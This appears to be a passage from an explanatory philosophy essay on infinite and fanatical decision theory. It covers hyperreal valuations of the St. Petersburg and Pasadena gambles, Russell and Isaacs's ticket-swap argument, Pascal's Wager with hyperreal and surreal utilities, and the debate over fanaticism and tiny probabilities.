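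Hyperreals don't remove this dependence on order, because each order has its own hyperreal sum. Adding the terms by payoff size, outwards from zero, gives an order that does not depend on the cards. Since the amounts 2ⁿ/n never shrink as n grows, the sum is again ln 2, up to an infinitesimal. But this rule can also rank Petrograd below St. Petersburg.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2009, in *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables*, that avoiding such results with a rule based only on prizes and probabilities has a drawback. Their example adds one extra coin flip to the St. Petersburg gamble S. Gamble H pays twice the prize of S if the extra coin lands heads, and 2 units if it lands tails. Gamble T does the reverse. Both H and T have a one-half chance of paying 2, a one-quarter chance of paying 4 and so on, exactly like S, so the rule must value all three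 equally. But whatever happens, H and T together pay 2 units more than two copies of S.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between gambles with identical distributions, and treats the difference between two equally good gambles as worth nothing. H, S and T have the same distribution, so H − S and S − T are both worth nothing. These two differences are therefore equally good, so the difference between them, (H − S) − (S − T) = H + T − 2S, is also worth nothing. But H + T − 2S is a guaranteed gain of 2 units. To avoid the contradiction, an agent who keeps the rule about differences has to prefer one gamble to another with the same prizes and chances.

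This conflict stays hidden with the standard ∞, because ∞ + ∞ and ∞ + ∞ + 2 are equal. It must appear once the gambles have values that can be subtracted. If we add by flips of the main coin, H contributes 1 + 1/2ⁿ on flip n and is worth ω + 1 − 1/2^ω, the same as the Petrograd gamble, although H has the St. Petersburg distribution. Adding half a unit to every St. Petersburg prize gives a gamble worth only about ω + ½, which therefore ranks below H even though it stochastically dominates H. The quantile rule respects both kinds of dominance, but under it the value of two gambles held together is not always the sum of their separate values.

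Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *When no price is right*, have since turned to nonstandard numbers and non-Archimedean preferences themselves.

Ord accepts a trade-off of this kind for infinite wholes in general, keeping the principle that improving every part makes the whole better and giving up the principle that rearranging the parts makes no difference. Schmied defends this choice by arguing that arbitrary rearrangement belongs to the cardinal conception of infinity, which is too coarse for this purpose. The argument is more convincing for a stream of utility, whose parts are ordered in time, than for a stack of cards. One commenter on Schmied's post gives an example where putting a single zero in front of two streams turns a tie into an infinite difference.

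### Ranking without infinite numbers

Several philosophers have tried to rank these gambles without giving them infinite values. Colyvan's relative expectation method (2008) subtracts one gamble's prize from the other's in each outcome, multiplies each difference by the outcome's probability, and adds the results. Petrograd always pays 1 unit more than St. Petersburg, so the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The same calculation puts the Altadena game, which adds 1 unit to every Pasadena payoff, exactly 1 unit above Pasadena. These sums have the same total in every order, so the method doesn't need an ultrafilter or a stopping point.

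Relative expectation breaks down when the differences are themselves infinite. In an example from Martin Peterson, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, two copies of the St. Petersburg gamble each offer a chance at a free ticket for another St. Petersburg gamble. One copy awards the ticket if the first heads comes on flip 2, and the other awards it if the first heads comes on flip 3. The ticket is twice as likely in the first case, so that copy is better. But relative expectation has to add +∞ to −∞, which is undefined. If the ticket is instead given the infinite hyperreal value ω, the better copy's advantage is ω/4 − ω/8 = ω/8, which is positive, so the two gambles can be ranked.

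Kenny Easwaran's proposal, also from 2008, is based on the average payoff over many plays. If a player fixes a large enough number of Pasadena games in advance, the average payoff per game is almost certain to be close to ln 2. Easwaran calls ln 2 the game's weak expectation, and it does not depend on the order of the cards. It is weak because the guarantee disappears if the player can decide after each game whether to continue. Such a player can almost certainly reach any profit she wants, whatever the fixed price per game.

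The St. Petersburg gamble has no finite weak expectation. William Feller proved in 1945 that its average payoff over N plays is typically close to log₂ N, which keeps growing as N increases. This resembles Ord's log₂ ω and is perhaps the best reason to take the smaller value seriously. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne (2016) combine Easwaran's idea with Colyvan's by taking weak expectations of the differences between gambles. Suppose one gamble pays the St. Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff on the same flips. It differs from the St. Petersburg gamble by the Pasadena payoff, whose weak expectation is ln 2, so it is better by ln 2.

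Bartha's relative utility is a ratio that compares two options, A and B, from a base-point Z that is no better than either. If A is worse than B, the ratio is roughly the probability p for which a gamble that gives B with probability p, and Z otherwise, is as good as A. Suppose Z is the St. Petersburg gamble, A is the Petrograd gamble, and B always pays 2 units more than St. Petersburg. A gamble with equal chances of B and Z adds one unit to St. Petersburg on average, as Petrograd does, so the relative utility of A to B is ½, and the calculation uses no infinite numbers.

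If the base-point is winning nothing, however, the relative utility of Petrograd to St. Petersburg is 1, even for an agent who strictly prefers Petrograd, because one extra unit is too small to affect a ratio of infinite values. Bartha sees an advantage in ratios because they avoid an arbitrary choice of infinite number. With ratios, it does not matter whether St. Petersburg is worth ω or 2ω, provided everything else scales with it. But his theory starts from the agent's preferences between mixtures and does not derive from the prizes what those preferences should be.

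The rankings that hold under every ultrafilter are exactly those given by an overtaking criterion, on which one option is better than another if its partial sums eventually exceed the other's and stay ahead. Ord says that anyone who only wants a ranking may as well use that criterion. Hyperreal values are for people who also want to know how much better one option is, or to use the values in further calculations.

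One objection to this approach is that it is just "asymptotics in disguise", a roundabout way of describing how fast sums grow. Ord has a good deal of sympathy with this objection, but replies that one could say the same about irrational numbers. Mathematicians can define π through a sequence of fractions, and could in principle replace every statement about the area of a circle with one about polygons with more and more sides. Treating π as a number makes mathematics much easier, and Ord expects the same of ω.

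The analogy is good as far as convenience goes. But polygons drawn inside and around the circle lead to the same π, whereas adding the St. Petersburg gamble by flips leads to ω and adding it by size leads to L, which is infinitely smaller.

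## Is a hyperreal a fair value, and does it let tiny chances decide?

A player who assigns a hyperreal value to the St. Petersburg gamble may still want to know what to give up for a ticket. That would be the gamble's fair value, the value of a guaranteed outcome exactly as good as playing. Russell and Isaacs argue that no such outcome exists, whatever numbers one uses.

Their argument uses an imaginary bidder, Lin. Every extra dollar is worth the same to her, she ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected value, and she always respects dominance. Any finite bid for a ticket is too low, as the shortened gambles showed. If she instead offers something worth more to her than any finite sum, such as a priceless painting, she bids too much, because every prize in the game is finite and she is certain to do better by keeping the painting. Anything she could offer is worth either no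 more than some finite sum or more than all of them, so there is no right bid.

Adding hyperreal numbers does not help us find a fair value for the St. Petersburg gamble. A bet that pays $1 if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and we can imagine a coin of that value even though none exists. The St. Petersburg gamble has no similar gap in its outcomes that an imaginary one could fill.

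The gamble is worth ω when we add by flips, and Ord's method gives the same value to a guaranteed unit of utility every year forever. An agent who accepts these values would be indifferent between the gamble and the endless stream, and would prefer the Petrograd gamble, worth about ω + 1, to the stream. Yet trading the stream for either gamble is certain to leave the agent with a finite prize. Adding by size of prize lowers the gamble's value to L, but the same problem remains, because a stream that brings one unit in years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is also worth L and also adds up to more than any prize.

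Russell and Isaacs name Chen and Rubio's theory in *Surreal Decisions* as one target. It measures utility in John Conway's surreal numbers, which include all the real numbers and all the infinite ordinals but still obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Chen and Rubio prove that an agent has surreal utilities exactly when their preferences are complete, transitive and independent, and satisfy a continuity axiom that allows surreal probabilities. They restrict the theory to finitely many states and leave infinite sums for later work, so it does not yet give the St. Petersburg gamble a value. The fair-value argument would be a problem for any extension that assigned it one, because a sure outcome worth that surreal number would still be better or worse than the gamble.

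### The ticket swap

Lin could accept all this and just rank the gamble without pricing it. But Russell and Isaacs have a second argument, about her preferences.

Lin wins a St. Petersburg ticket, A, at auction. Someone in Long Beach then offers to exchange it for ticket B, from a separate St. Petersburg game, and to add $100. The round trip costs $50. Ticket B plus a net gain of $50 looks better to her than ticket A, so she goes. On the doorstep she learns that the first heads in game B came on flip 4, so ticket B is worth $16 and the swap would bring her $116. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have refused the swap whatever finite amount B had paid, so her choices were certain to leave her $50 worse off than staying at home.

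She breaks the Countable Sure Thing Principle. This rule applies when the possibilities are divided into finitely or countably many events, each with a positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall, and if B is also strictly better given one of the events, it is strictly better overall. Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, a central part of orthodox decision theory, is the same rule for finitely many events.

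Lin prefers ticket B given any particular result of the A flips, and ticket A given any particular result of the B flips. The countable principle would therefore make each ticket strictly better than the other.

However Lin measures the gamble's value, the story requires only that she prefers an unplayed ticket to any finite sum, and a ticket with $50 added to a similar ticket without it. Methods that rank gambles without infinite numbers, such as Colyvan's, therefore do not protect her. Hyperreals lead to the same result, since ω + 50 is more than ω beforehand and 116 is less than ω afterwards.

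If Lin foresees her change of mind, she will avoid the loss by staying at home. But in a variant, the other ticket holder is coming to her, and will tell her the result of the A flips before offering B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she will accept, because any result of A will disappoint her. Before the meeting, she thinks that B minus $100 is worse than A minus $50, so she would pay $50 to cancel. She could instead have met the person for free and refused the trade.

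A more radical objection comes from the "time-slice" view of rationality, which Brian Hedden and others defend. On this view, no rules of rationality link choices made at different times, so Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose reasonably and together do badly. Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection would equally undermine the same kind of argument for Savage's finite principle, since new information can also lead people who violate that principle into a sure loss. They add that the argument can be about which plans Lin endorses now, which requires no rule linking her choices over time.

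This reply works against anyone who accepts Savage's principle because of such arguments, but it gives someone who rejects both no reason to accept the countable version.

The principle allows infinite values. Russell and Isaacs show that someone can accept it and still think a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. But it excludes any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from some baseline. They admit that this exclusion is hard to believe. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years was large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but someone could use them to construct a St. Petersburg gamble and lead him into the same losses as Lin.

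### What the replies cost

Ord accepts that the values he assigns to gambles conflict with the idea that a gamble should never be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. His best guess is that we have to abandon this idea in infinite cases, and he notes that James Cain showed in 1995 that similar dominance arguments must fail there. He expects abandoning it to have drawbacks but does not work out what they are.

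Lin's $50 is one drawback. Another is that dominance fails, at least when a guaranteed infinite outcome is among the options. The endless stream worth ω has a lower value than the Petrograd gamble, even though it turns out better however the coin lands. Preserving dominance was a main reason for preferring hyperreals to the standard ∞, so this failure weakens the case for them.

Ord also considers denying that guaranteed outcomes can have lesser infinities, such as L, as their values. The St. Petersburg gamble would then rank above every finite outcome and below every infinite one, and nobody could swap a sure thing worth L for a ticket. This option is open only to someone who adds by size of prize, since adding by flips gives the gamble the full value ω. Denying these values also conflicts with Ord's treatment of time. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation with limited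 energy could last forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods between spells of activity. Ord values such a future at around log ω, a lesser infinity. Denying that it can have this value would mean giving up a single method for valuing both gambles and futures.

Pruss (2022), in *Hyperreal expected value*, sketches a way to keep all the outcomes. Prizes have values in one hyperreal field, and gambles have values in a larger one. The larger field can contain numbers that are greater than every finite prize but less than every infinite prize in the smaller field, and the value of the St. Petersburg gamble is one of these numbers. If two gambles have prizes from the smaller field and one pays more in every case, that one has the higher value. Doubling every prize doubles a gamble's value, and the value of two gambles held together is the sum of their values.

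Pruss says that the sketch still needs checking, and one step does need repair. That step assumes that every set of numbers has a least upper bound in some larger field, but the finite numbers have none in any larger field, for the same reason that they have none in the hyperreals. The construction seems to need only some number in the gap between a set and its existing upper bounds, and a larger field can provide one.

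Even if the proof works, it does not give the gamble a fair value, because no prize is allowed to have the value it assigns. If someone adds a prize worth exactly that much, the original argument applies again, and valuing the gamble requires a still larger field. The rule about sums also means that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's gambles H, S and T cannot all have the same value, although their prizes and chances are identical.

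Neither Pruss's proposal nor Ord's ban on lesser infinities helps Lin, because under both she still prefers an unplayed ticket to every finite sum. That preference is enough to lead her to make the trip to Long Beach.

### Pascal's Wager and the chance of an infinite prize

Hyperreals improve one well-known argument about infinite prizes, Pascal's Wager. If salvation is worth kω and God exists with probability p, Ord values the wager at pkω. Hájek's beer drinker, who has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of ending up a believer, gets only a millionth of that. Chen and Rubio reach the same result with surreal numbers, so wagering outright is better than leaving the matter to a coin or a lottery. This version is less faithful to Pascal, who wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that this fits his view that salvation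 is the best thing possible. But if salvation is worth ω, salvation plus an apple is worth slightly more.

The finer values also make evidence matter again. Chen and Rubio describe an agent who thinks any of three gods might exist. Zeus gives his followers ω and everyone else −ω. Athena gives everyone ω. Apollo gives atheists ω and all believers −ω. If there is no god, every choice is worth 100.

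| Probability of Zeus, Athena, Apollo, no god | Value of following Zeus | Value of atheism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 10 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1ω + 50 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The right choice depends on the probabilities, so the Wager no longer lets someone arrive at religion without weighing the evidence. But any difference in the multiples of ω, however small, outweighs every finite consideration. Chen and Rubio give the example of Theresa, who thinks there is a 60% chance that Odin is the true god and a 40% chance that Ra is. She expects the true god to reward only his own followers, with a value of ω. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no finite sum of money would make it worth switching to Ra. The same would be true if she thought Odin more likely by only a billionth.

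How the St. Petersburg gamble compares with such long shots depends on how we add up its value. If we cut off the sum by size of prize, the gamble is worth only the lesser infinity L, so Ord ranks even a one-in-a-billion chance of ω above it. If we cut it off by number of flips, the gamble is worth ω, so it beats a 99% chance of ω, which is worth 0.99ω. The prizes and probabilities are the same in both calculations, so someone choosing between the gamble and a remote chance of heaven needs a reason from outside the hyperreals to prefer one cut-off rule.

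Either way, any positive real probability of playing the St. Petersburg gamble is worth more than any finite amount. An agent could avoid this conclusion by assigning the gamble or the afterlife an infinitesimal probability, since a 1/ω chance of ω is worth only 1 unit. Chen and Rubio think such a probability could be reasonable for someone who once would have refused any price for a ticket to salvation, but sells it after seeing a great deal of evidence that it is fake. But if that person starts with a positive real probability, evidence whose likelihoods are positive real numbers cannot make it infinitesimal, because Bayes's rule only multiplies the odds by the ratio of those likelihoods.

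### The same problem with finite prizes

Tiny chances can decide even when the prizes are finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal has only finitely many readers, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence. A large enough finite reward would make the Wager work at that probability, and therefore for every reader who gives God's existence a positive probability.

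Such bets rest on fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good enough prize, however small, is better than a certain modest good. In Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger will keep the promise is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 days, so he hands over the wallet.

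*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses another story to show that fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, so its owner almost certainly dies that night.

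There are three ways to respond:

- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- Reject one of the trades, and hold that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. They call this timidity, and for someone who maximises expected value it requires an upper limit on the value of finite rewards.
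- Deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

The first response brings back the St. Petersburg paradox, even for people who do not maximise expected utility. For a fanatic, given any reward x₀, there is some reward x₁ such that a one-half chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. There is also some x₂ such that a one-quarter chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that pays x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼ and so on is then better than each of its prizes.

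Hayden Wilkinson (2022) thinks that rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) sets out what Wilkinson regards as his own strongest argument. Suppose a tiny chance of a huge good is not better than a modest good for certain. Suppose also that we care about the total amount of good, and are very unsure how much there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If this uncertainty is wide enough, the modest good hardly raises the chance that the total will reach any given level, while the gamble on the huge good raises it more. The gamble is then better by stochastic dominance.

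Wilkinson assumes that a known amount of good in the distant past should make no difference to the choice. So if historians found out exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was, the long shot would no longer be better, whatever they found. An opponent of fanaticism must therefore prefer the long shot while knowing that further research would certainly remove the preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

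Russell replies that fanatics do the same thing. His argument uses a principle he calls Negative Reflection: if one option is no better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is no better overall. Take two independent St. Petersburg-type gambles, the second with slightly higher prizes. The second is better by stochastic dominance. But once its result is known, whatever it is, the second gamble is worth only a finite prize, and so is no better than the first, which is still unplayed. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance therefore violates Negative Reflection, much as Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle on the doorstep.

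This means Wilkinson's premises cannot all be true, but it does not show that fanaticism is false. Russell finds that restricted versions of such principles can still support fanaticism, while the general versions count against it. He does not know which side is right.

Ord accepts that his own theory is fanatical. Because similar problems arise with finite prizes, he doubts that the solution lies in how we treat infinity. His best guess is that taking the long shot would be better, but that morality is not demanding enough to require it. That is a reasonable answer when someone is asked to make a large sacrifice for a tiny chance of helping others. It does not help with the devil's tickets, where only the dying person's own life is at stake and the last ticket seems worse than the first.
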